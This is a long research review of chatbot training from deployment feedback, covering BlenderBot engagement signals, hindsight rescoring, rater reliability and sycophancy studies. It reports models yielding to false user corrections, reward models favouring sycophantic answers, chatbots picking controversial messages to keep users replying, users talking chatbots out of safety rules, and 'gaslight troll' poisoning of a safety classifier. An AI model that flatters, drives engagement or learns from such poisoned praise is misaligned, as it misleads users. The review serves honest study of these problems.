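*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) drew on far more data. Meta had released 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot wrote to members of the public between August 2022 and January 2023, along with the users' messages. The team labelled each BlenderBot message as good or bad according to what the user did next. The signals were whether the user replied at all, whether the reply had at least 5 or at least 20 words, and whether it was positive, not negative, or joyful. The last three also required a reply of at least 5 words, because the programs that detected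 emotion did badly on very short messages.

For each signal, the team trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation up to and including BlenderBot's message, without seeing the user's reply. The classifier then reranked 20 candidate answers from a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, so the chatbot didn't change. On test sets where guessing would be right half the time, the classifiers were right 60% to 76% of the time. The team also tried to predict how much longer the conversation would last, but dropped this signal because accuracy stayed below 60%.

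Five crowdworkers compared each chosen answer with ordinary BlenderBot's and voted between them. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen answer won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 judged the other properties and agreed with the researchers' judgements more than 90% of the time.

| Signal | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information | Seeks information off topic |
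|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% | 3.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% | 4.5% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| Not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% | 8.0% |
| Positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% | 3.5% |
| Joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% | 8.0% |

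Only long replies and joyful replies gave a statistically significant lead at the 5% level. Choosing answers that were likely to get any reply didn't help, and it produced the most controversial messages. Pang and colleagues suggest that such messages provoke users into replying once more. A long reply can also be a tirade rather than a sign of interest. The classifier for 20-word replies picked more unfriendly messages than ordinary BlenderBot wrote, but the difference was only 25 against 18 out of 200, and the share of controversial messages didn't change.

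Selecting for joy halved the share of controversial messages, but Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as social injustice. Three of the signals, including joy, also raised the share of off-topic questions from 3% to 8%. The team's explanation is that slightly irrelevant questions keep the user engaged.

The workers who preferred these answers were reading other people's conversations and had been instructed to look for a "sensible, engaging, and friendly" message. The team didn't put the new versions online, so nobody knows whether BlenderBot's users would have enjoyed them more. Still, the results fit the finding by Jaques and colleagues that how people feel about an answer indicates its quality better than how long they keep talking.

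### Scoring each word in hindsight

A sentiment score discards most of what a reply contains. If a user writes "I said YES or NO only", a classifier can detect the annoyance, but the score doesn't record that the answer was too long. The hindsight method of Kleine Buening and colleagues is meant to keep that information by using the reply to rescore each token of the answer.

Let x be the conversation so far, y the chatbot's answer and o the user's next message. For the rescoring, the researchers add o to the prompt, with a note that this is a future message from the user and that the model should use it to guide its answer. The training signal for token number i is the change in its log-probability:

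Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

Training makes tokens with a positive signal more probable when the model sees x alone, and tokens with a negative signal less probable.

In the example about whether water is wet, suppose that "YES" had a probability of 60% at first and 90% with the user's objection in the model's context. The signal for "YES" is log(0.9 / 0.6), or about +0.4. Suppose also that the comma after it, which begins the surplus words, falls from 50% to 5%. The comma's signal is log(0.05 / 0.5), or about −2.3. Training then makes "YES" slightly more likely and strongly discourages the model from continuing after it. These probabilities are invented, but the researchers' visualisations show the same pattern. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, the words "Quick", "Hey" and "Just" received strongly negative signals. When the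 user changed the subject and asked for 27 times 4, the signals were close to zero.

The researchers tested the method on WildFeedback, a selection of about 20,000 WildChat conversations in which users had expressed some feedback. They removed roughly 6,000 that ended after a single answer. The remaining 14,000 contained about 50,000 sets of context, answer and follow-up. ChatGPT had written the answers, so the models in training rescored another model's words instead of their own. The researchers acknowledge that the update therefore only approximates the method's live version.

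The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The last column is for an equally large random sample of WildChat, not selected for feedback.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Qwen3-8B, after random chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
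| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (hard mathematics and coding) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The larger model improved on all five benchmarks. The smaller one had the largest gain, 8.2 points on general requests, but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding. The larger model also lost 0.6 points there when it trained on random chats. Two versions of Olmo 3, another open model, gained at most 1.8 points on any benchmark. Many of these changes are small and could be partly due to chance, but all four models improved at following instructions.

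The method also adapted quickly to individual simulated users. A language model played a user who wanted short, casual summaries suitable for beginners, and complained when it didn't get them. After 50 exchanges, the trained assistant's summaries beat those of the original more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges more than 95% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the assistant unlearned the old style and learned the new one. The same language model played the user and judged the results, so the test shows that the assistant learned to write summaries that this model rated highly.

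### The hidden reward and mistaken replies

The argument that the hindsight method implicitly maximises a user's hidden reward rests on two idealised assumptions. Kleine Buening and colleagues write r(x, y, o) for the value to the user of continuing the conversation with message o after answer y. Their first assumption is that users tend to send the messages they value most:

p(o | x, y) = p(o | x) × exp(r(x, y, o)) / Z(x, y)

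Here p(o | x) is how likely the message would be if nobody knew the answer, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second assumption is that adding o to the prompt changes the model's probabilities exactly as Bayes' rule would:

π(y | x, o) = π(y | x) × p(o | x, y) / p(o | x)

Dividing by π(y | x), taking logarithms and inserting the first assumption gives a training signal for the whole answer of

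log[π(y | x, o) / π(y | x)] = r(x, y, o) − log Z(x, y)

The score, averaged over the replies a user might send, equals the user's reward for the answer minus log Z. Kleine Buening and colleagues stress that real users and models don't fit this equation exactly.

Another problem is that Z depends on the answer, so it can change which answer scores higher. Suppose that after one answer every possible reply is worth 5 to the user, and after another every reply is worth 1. Then log Z is 5 for the first answer and 1 for the second, and both receive a signal of zero, although the user much prefers the first.

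The second assumption also fits the example badly. Someone who heard only the complaint "I said YES or NO only" would infer that the answer had been too long, so Bayes' rule would make the surplus words more probable. The method works only if they become less probable. In practice they do, because the model is prompted to treat the complaint as guidance for a better answer. The method's results therefore support it more than this derivation does.

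Treating the user's reply as guidance works well when the user is right. But suppose the chatbot tells a traveller that Finland uses the euro, and the traveller wrongly insists that it uses the krone. If the model rejects the correction, the probability it assigns to "euro" might fall from 95% to 90% after it sees the reply, a signal of about −0.05. If it accepts the correction and the probability falls to 5%, the signal is about −2.9, and training discourages the correct answer for everyone who asks. The method has no outside source of truth, so its only protection is the model's resistance to false corrections, and a sycophantic model would learn its users' mistakes.

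Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish well-meant replies from manipulative ones, and suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt to help the model interpret feedback. They didn't train on deliberately false corrections. The larger Qwen3 model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, barely changed, from 36.6% to 36.5%, which is mildly reassuring about training on ordinary chat logs.

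### Between imitation and reward

The hindsight method resembles imitation because it moves the model towards target word probabilities instead of scoring the whole answer. But those probabilities come from the same model when it has more information, and the user's words are never a target. The method also resembles reward learning, because training can make a word less likely and, in the live version, the model learns from answers it wrote itself.

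To check whether the gains from hindsight came from copying ChatGPT, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3 model to imitate the ChatGPT answers in the same conversations. Its score on general requests fell from 37.9 to 18.9, and its score for following instructions fell from 81.9 to 73.2, so copying didn't produce the gains. The comparison is weak evidence about imitation in general, because some of the answers came from the outdated GPT-3.5 and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

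Another limit of the method, which reward learning doesn't share, is that the model can learn only what it would already do if it had seen the user's reply in advance. The model learns nothing useful from a complaint it can't act on, whereas a reward can reinforce a good answer that it found by luck.

In an extreme case, *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) applied the same kind of self-training to science questions, starting from a raw language model that had never been trained to follow instructions. The model couldn't use feedback, and its success rate fell to 0% within a few training steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which requires only a signal of whether each answer was right, improved the same model.

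Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, drew a reward and a hindsight signal from the same replies. Language models played a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. A judge model read each reply and voted on whether the assistant had done well, which became the reward. For the hindsight signal, the judge condensed any correction in the reply into a short hint, and the assistant rescored its answer given the hint. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the assistant satisfied the user on the first attempt three times in a row.

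| Training signal | Average number of sessions |
|---|---|
| Reward and hints | 10.3 |
| Reward only | 14.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 |

The two signals complement each other. Almost any reply can be judged good or bad, but hints give more detail about what to change, and a reply like "thanks, looks good" contains nothing to turn into a hint. Hints also made training unstable, because a hint can change the probability of a few words so much that they dominate the update. Wang and colleagues therefore capped the change for each word and chose hints that left the model's most likely words largely the same. When they picked hints at random with a larger model, the combined method took 16.1 sessions instead of 12.5, no better than the reward alone.

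The test probably favours the reward, because a judge can easily check each user's preferences. The student objected to bold type and numbered lists, the teaching assistant wanted answers of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher looked for phrases such as "well done!". The hints also differ from the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which puts the user's whole message into the prompt. An assistant may not need training to meet personal preferences like these, since one that simply kept notes on its users took 14.5 sessions.

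### A less favourable replication

In August 2026, Li, Pan and colleagues tested the hindsight method again in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* and found almost no benefit. They used MemoryBench, a collection of tasks in which a language model plays the user and comments on the assistant's answers. They trained Qwen3-8B and Mistral's open model Ministral3-14B, then tested them on new tasks. Before imitation or DPO training, the model used the feedback to rewrite its answers.

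| Training | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Imitating the rewritten answers | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| DPO on rewritten and original answers | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| Hindsight from the whole reply | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| Hindsight from necessary corrections only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| The same, plus a second model for optional changes | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Hindsight from the whole reply raised both models' scores by about two to three points on short tasks with short answers, but lowered them by nearly five points on long tasks with long answers.

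Li and colleagues blame user replies that mix different kinds of content. A user might correct a fact, ask for an analogy from the kitchen and request an unrelated poem in one message. Every good answer to the original question needs the right fact, but only some users want kitchen analogies. The original method puts the whole reply into the hindsight prompt, so the model may learn to give everyone kitchen analogies.

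Their own method first has the model split each user reply into separate points. The main model learns in hindsight only from points that any valid answer would have to satisfy. A second model learns to suggest optional changes where the request seems to call for them, and neither model learns from the remaining points. In a sample of real conversations from WildChat, Qwen3-8B classed only 19% of the points as necessary corrections, 43% as optional and 38% as unusable.

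The comparison isn't entirely even, because the new method used a learning rate ten times as high and added a penalty for drifting from the original model. But when Li and colleagues removed only the reply splitting from their method, Ministral's score fell from 53.2 to 51.3, so the splitting itself seems to help.

The simulated users also made the task easier than real ones would. A language model classified 97.0% of the MemoryBench tasks as containing relevant, specific and actionable feedback, compared with 50.4% of the tasks from real conversations. Researchers disagree about whether real follow-ups are too noisy to learn from. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral on 15,000 real examples, it gained 3.8 points in following instructions and 2.5 on general requests. On new requests from real users, a reward model scored Ministral's answers above the original ChatGPT ones only about one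 percentage point more often than before training.

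## Studies of how reliable ratings and user messages are

Human judgements can be unreliable in three ways, and each affects training differently. A careless rater skims an answer or presses the wrong button, and might well choose differently if asked again. Raters with different tastes each choose consistently but disagree with one another, for example when one prefers short answers and another prefers long ones. Raters who share a bias make the same mistakes, so they agree with one another.

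More data averages out careless errors if they are random, but it doesn't remove a bias that raters share. When raters' tastes differ, more data only shows more precisely what the majority likes. Researchers usually measure reliability by how often raters agree, but a shared bias raises agreement, so high agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right.

### How often paid raters agree

The contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers in 2022 agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, an early public collection of preference comparisons from Anthropic.

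Agreement rates in newer studies are not much higher. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, human raters agreed on almost 80% of 300 comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports, and two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time.

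These percentages look better than they are, because two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa and similar measures correct for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the research reports, it was (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.43. It was higher for law and regulation (0.50) than for the arts (0.35), where taste presumably matters more.

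The highest recent figure is a kappa of 0.89, which *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports for more than 40,000 comparisons collected by Nvidia. The kappa is weighted, so strong disagreements count more than slight ones. Three to five people rated each pair on a six-point scale. The team then kept the three ratings that agreed best and discarded the pair if even these were far apart. The 0.89 therefore measures agreement after this filtering and is a poor guide to how often the raters originally agreed.

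An older Nvidia dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), shows how much such processing can matter. Its kappa for helpfulness ratings was 0.47 at first and 0.71 after reviewers had checked the work. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) included the ratings that Nvidia had left out because of strong disagreement, and obtained 0.39 for the preferences the scores implied. It reported 0.27 for MultiPref, another dataset with four raters per pair.

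### Is it taste or carelessness?

Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreements between raters are not mistakes, which would weaken the case for removing them. They looked for pairs on which raters had preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then examined 50 such pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, sometimes several for one pair.

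| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Literary or artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty of the answer | 10% | 10% |
| Error in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of the remaining disagreements concerned refusals. Errors contributed to disagreement in at most a quarter of the pairs, typically because some raters missed a mistake or thought it less serious than others did. Standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were split as when they agreed, so a chatbot trained on such rewards would learn the majority's taste as if everyone shared it.

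But the researchers were explaining other people's choices after the fact. If one answer is longer, length is a plausible explanation even for a random choice. Asking the same person to choose twice is a better way to separate taste from carelessness, since someone with a settled taste should make the same choice again.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their own judgments. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases overall, 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

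If each person had a fixed preference and made random errors, 68% agreement with their own earlier judgements would imply errors in 20% of judgements, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is so small that the 68% could easily be off by ten points. Still, these people agreed with themselves no more often than paid raters typically agree with one another, which suggests that some apparent differences of taste come from unstable judgements.

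Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest that this instability may arise because raters sometimes have no opinion. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. Chatbot raters can't skip a question when they have no view on it. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one rater scored the same exchange ("Hello", followed by a standard greeting) 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

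Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistent raters can skew ratings in one direction. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. When two requests meant the same thing, a person's scores for them differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17% of cases. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

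The scale itself could produce part of this pattern, because somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The pattern therefore may not mean that careless people are more permissive. Either way, a developer who treats such errors as neutral would end up with a more lenient chatbot than the consistent raters wanted.

Wu tested how firmly raters hold their preferences. Fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. Shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

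The result shows that the reasons raters write down are poor evidence of why they chose an answer. Failing to notice a swap doesn't prove that the first choice was arbitrary, because participants could no longer see both answers and may have forgotten which was which.

### Do people prefer to hear that they are right?

Shared bias is harder to detect, because asking the same people again, or more people like them, would give the same result. Researchers need an independent standard, such as facts they can check. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study done mostly at Anthropic, used this approach to test for sycophancy.

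They first used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an existing set of human preferences, on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices when the others were equal. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

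In the second test, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. For each one, the team prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that agreed with the user. To make the sycophantic answer persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

The reward model used to train Claude 2, an assistant Anthropic released in 2023, scored the sycophantic answer higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. This may be largely because it favored fuller answers, since the bare correction explained nothing. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

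Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Five of them judged each pair. The test was harder than most rating work because they couldn't look anything up and had to choose between a good explanation and an unusually persuasive falsehood. But it was easier in that they were judging somebody else's mistake, not their own.

These results fit a mixture of error and bias. Crowdworkers who don't know the facts can mistake false claims for true ones or true claims for false ones, and more careful checking would reduce these errors. Raters' liking for agreement shifts ratings only toward responses that agree with them, and this bias would remain even if every rater read carefully.

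One later dataset seems to show much less of this bias. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Nvidia told its raters to concentrate on substance and had them explain their choices. Only 1.4% of the explanations mentioned factors related to sycophancy, according to a language model's classification. Good instructions may well have helped, but the figure may also understate the bias, because few people would write that they chose an answer because it agreed with the user, and Wu's swaps show how easily raters produce reasons that can't have guided their choice.

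Newer tests, like the one by Shapira and colleagues, have mostly examined models. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give up an answer when the user objects. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages of training from the raw language model to the released assistant. Raw models rarely gave in, but every version with further training gave in to some extent.

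That further training begins with supervised fine-tuning, so preference comparisons are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. A model can also learn to give in by imitating example conversations in which the assistant gives in. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began.

In their review *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that researchers label answers sycophantic without studying how people perceive them.

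### What users say without being asked

Unlike paid raters, ordinary users rarely judge anything on purpose. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, to see what users do instead.

| Type of user message | Share of all user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| New attempt at the same request, with feedback | 26.5% |
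| New attempt at the same request, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

Excluding first requests, which have no earlier reply to respond to, 36% of messages are new attempts with feedback and 1.7% are praise. Praise is rare partly because satisfied users often leave without saying anything. Users who have given up also leave, and the two look the same in the log.

This is a serious problem for any method that depends on finding satisfied users. A developer who accepts only explicit praise keeps about 12 of every 1,000 messages, and even these are hard to identify reliably. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of the praise and wrongly flags only 2% of the other messages. Out of 1,000 messages, it would flag about 11 that are praise and 20 that aren't, so nearly two thirds of the flagged messages would be errors.

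When a user praises a chatbot's answer, the model should imitate that answer rather than the praise. The self-feeding chatbot avoided a shortage of examples by treating users as satisfied unless they seemed unhappy. With an assistant, that rule would mostly select users' new requests, which the assistant should not imitate.

Feedback that asks for something different is about 21 times as common as praise, which is one reason why recent methods learn from complaints and corrections. But the count probably includes messages that weren't criticism. GPT-4o identified feedback by comparing each later message with the user's first request, without seeing the chatbot's answers. For example, one user asked what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then asked how different social classes there see it, and GPT-4o counted the second question as feedback. The user may have found the first answer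 lacking, or may simply have been asking the next question.

Jin and colleagues also found that users' tastes differ widely. They used language models to summarise what 5,000 WildChat users seemed to want. About 50% preferred long, informative answers and 36% preferred concise ones, while 60% wanted expert-level answers and 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow. One user's accurate complaint that an answer is too long may therefore be misleading about what another user wants.

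### The case that user feedback is too noisy

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied feedback in user messages from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a website where people try out and compare chatbots. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, whereas earlier work had labelled only selected messages that contained feedback.

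Their categories were praise, no feedback and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, correcting it, and asking for clarification. Two of them independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether the feedback was positive, negative or absent, and 0.60 on the exact category. People can therefore recognise feedback fairly consistently when they read the whole conversation.

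By this definition, about 72% of the labelled LMSYS messages and 92% of the WildChat ones contained feedback. Jin and colleagues' count for WildChat, which includes praise and repeated requests, comes to about 45% of later messages. The WildChat sample here was only 34 conversations, some of them long, but the gap also shows how much the figure depends on what counts as feedback.

Automatic detection worked much less well. With an improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Some of the noise in this kind of training data therefore comes from the detector rather than from users.

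Liu and colleagues then used the detector to examine which requests lead to praise. From each collection, they took 1,000 requests whose answers users had praised, 1,000 whose answers users had complained about and 1,000 at random, and scored them with a tool that detects toxic language. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the rest. Reading through examples, the researchers found that users tended to praise the chatbot for going along with improper requests. Some users talked it out of its safety rules, then used praise to encourage it to continue.

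A chatbot that learned from this praise would be rewarded for ignoring its rules. A better satisfaction filter wouldn't help, because these users really are satisfied. It is unclear how common the problem is, since the difference in toxicity was small and the researchers didn't count the improper requests. Its frequency also depends on who the users are. In LMSYS, where many people test a chatbot's limits, the requests that led to praise were the lowest in quality, while in WildChat they were the highest, perhaps because people are pleased when a chatbot handles a difficult, well-described task.

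Because of these doubts about praise, Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers to requests that had led to complaints, once from the request alone and once with the original answer and the complaint included. They then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers. For comparison, they also trained the models on new answers to random requests, and separately used KTO to make praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely.

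GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench. The table gives the results for the models trained on WildChat data.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised answers (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
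| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised requests | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model. Showing that model the complaint raised scores further on MT-Bench but clearly lowered them on WildBench, where Vicuna ended up below its starting point. With the LMSYS data, the complaints helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again lowered both models' scores on WildBench.

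Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests. A model that has learned to satisfy unstated wishes may follow such requests less exactly. This fits what Li and colleagues later found, that only some of what users ask for in a follow-up belongs in every good answer.

### The case that the judges are at fault

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful and that AI judges fail to detect the improvement. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had a large model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, revise the criticised answers with and without the complaint. They used a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. In a separate test, they gave it the two revisions without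 the complaint and had it choose the better one.

| Result on real complaints | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem fixed without seeing the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Problem fixed after seeing the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with the complaint | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| The same, where only that revision had fixed the problem | 34% | 54% |

Both models fixed more problems when given the complaint, but the judge usually preferred the revision made without it. The judge did little better in cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem (215 for the large model and 274 for the small one).

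The first two rows of the table show that models can act on feedback, but not that the revised answers were better, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues defined success as dealing with the user's complaint. A model that has read the complaint is almost bound to do this more often than one that has to guess it. If the user was wrong, giving in to the mistake would also count as a success.

The verdicts on whether a problem was fixed are also uncertain. Human annotators checked 63 of them on real data, and their kappa with the AI judge was only 0.24. Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if one verdict is much more common than the other. In *PairPref* (2026), a study of how assistants use personal preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of one set of labels but had a kappa slightly below zero, because they gave nearly everything the same label. For the 63 verdicts, a kappa of 0.24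 would mean 62% raw agreement if the annotators and the AI judge each called half of the revisions successful, and 81% if each called 85% successful.

Even 81% would be a problem for the last row of the table, because that row depends on both verdicts being right. Suppose both of the large model's revisions really fixed the problem in 700 of the 1,000 cases, and each verdict had a 10% chance of being wrong. In 63 of those cases, the judge would correctly pass the revision made with the complaint and wrongly fail the other. The judge would have no particular reason to prefer the first revision in these 63 cases, yet they would make up almost 30% of the 215 in which it supposedly should have.

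The 1,000 complaints were also a selected group, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues had first removed feedback that reflected only one user's wishes, such as asking for a vegan version after requesting a pasta recipe. Gemini 3 Flash classified only 47.9% of the feedback as likely to improve the answer for everyone, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications. The results therefore don't cover the other half of the feedback, which a method without such a filter would also learn from.

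The study's stronger evidence comes from artificial errors. Gemini 3 Flash damaged good answers to 500 hard technical questions in four ways, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial step, and wrote complaints a user might send. In a manual check, 92% of the damaged answers were wrong, and the human annotators agreed well with the AI judge about which revisions fixed the error (kappa 0.81).

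The large model repaired 86% of these errors without help and 96% with the complaint. Even a complaint that said only "Wrong." helped somewhat. When only the revision made with the complaint repaired the error, the judge chose that revision 55% of the time for the large model and 81% of the time for the small one. A plausible explanation for the difference is that errors a strong model can't find when revising are also hard for a similar model to notice when judging. Without the complaint, the models made more stylistic changes, which the judge seems to have favored.

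This weakens the case made by Liu and colleagues, who also relied on AI models to judge the results. A judge that overlooks corrections to difficult problems might well underrate the trained models on WildBench, and do so less on the easier MT-Bench. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers without training a model on them, so they haven't shown that training on complaints would help on hard requests. They also didn't ask people to choose between the revisions, because a small trial showed that the answers were too long and specialised for people to compare reliably.

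*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compares AI judges with users. Its 87 participants chose between an answer that drew on information about them and one that didn't. When the chatbot had ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalised answer in 39% of comparisons and the plain one in 42%. When it was told to personalise as much as possible, they preferred the personalised answer in 35% and the plain one in 49%. AI judges and reward models favoured the personalised answers much more often than the participants did. Even where users had a clear preference, an AI judge predicted it only 60% of the time.

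A simple model trained on other participants' choices predicted a participant's choices correctly 73% of the time. Returning participants repeated their own clear preferences only slightly more often, so there may be little left to predict. Users' judgements were unstable, but they evidently contained information that the AI judge had missed.

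## Tests with wrong, hostile or manipulated feedback

Most of the users and raters in these studies were at worst careless, biased or undecided. A public chatbot also has users who abuse it or deliberately teach it bad behaviour. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) study how to learn from the helpful users and ignore the "trolls". They report that crowdworkers who read a sample of conversations with BlenderBot 3 judged 31% of the users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate.

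### Trolls among the users

Ju and colleagues trained a model on labeled messages from simulated users, half of whom were trolls. The model classified messages as safe or unsafe and did not write dialogue. The training set contained 200 messages, about ten from each user. Crowdworkers had written the messages for an earlier project, and the researchers created the trolls by mislabeling some of the messages.

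The table shows the classifier's error rate, averaged over safe and unsafe messages so that guessing would give 50%. Without trolls, the error rate was 4%.

| Type of troll | Standard training | Checking each message | Checking users and messages | All troll data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| The same, with messages that are hard to judge | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
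| Labels 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Calls everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Calls everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Writes only disguised unsafe messages and calls them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

To find bad labels, the researchers trained a classifier on part of the data and had it predict the labels of the rest. The simpler method in the table discards a message when the prediction differs from the user's label. The better method also discards everything from users whose labels differ from the predictions too often, because somebody who mislabels one message has probably mislabelled others. Against ordinary trolls, it gained 19 of the 23 percentage points that perfect removal would have gained, but only 54% of the messages it discarded were mislabelled.

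Discarding whole users without checking individual messages worked less well, with an error rate of 23%, because even trolls label some messages correctly. Another method gave each message a trust score that combined a check of its own label with the average for the user's other messages, and had an error rate of 15%. On the BlenderBot 3 conversations, a version of this score also identified bad messages better than a method that considered each message alone.

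Ordinary trolls made 40% of the labels wrong. Under the earlier rule for random flips, a developer would need about 25 times as many labels to compensate, so finding the trolls takes much less work than collecting more data.

No method beat standard training against the last type, which Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls", and most did worse. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of these trolls' disguised messages, so the check had little to learn from and tended to discard the wrong data. Ju and colleagues point out that chat logs without labels resemble this case, because nothing marks a troll's message as bad. Unfiltered imitation training uses such logs.

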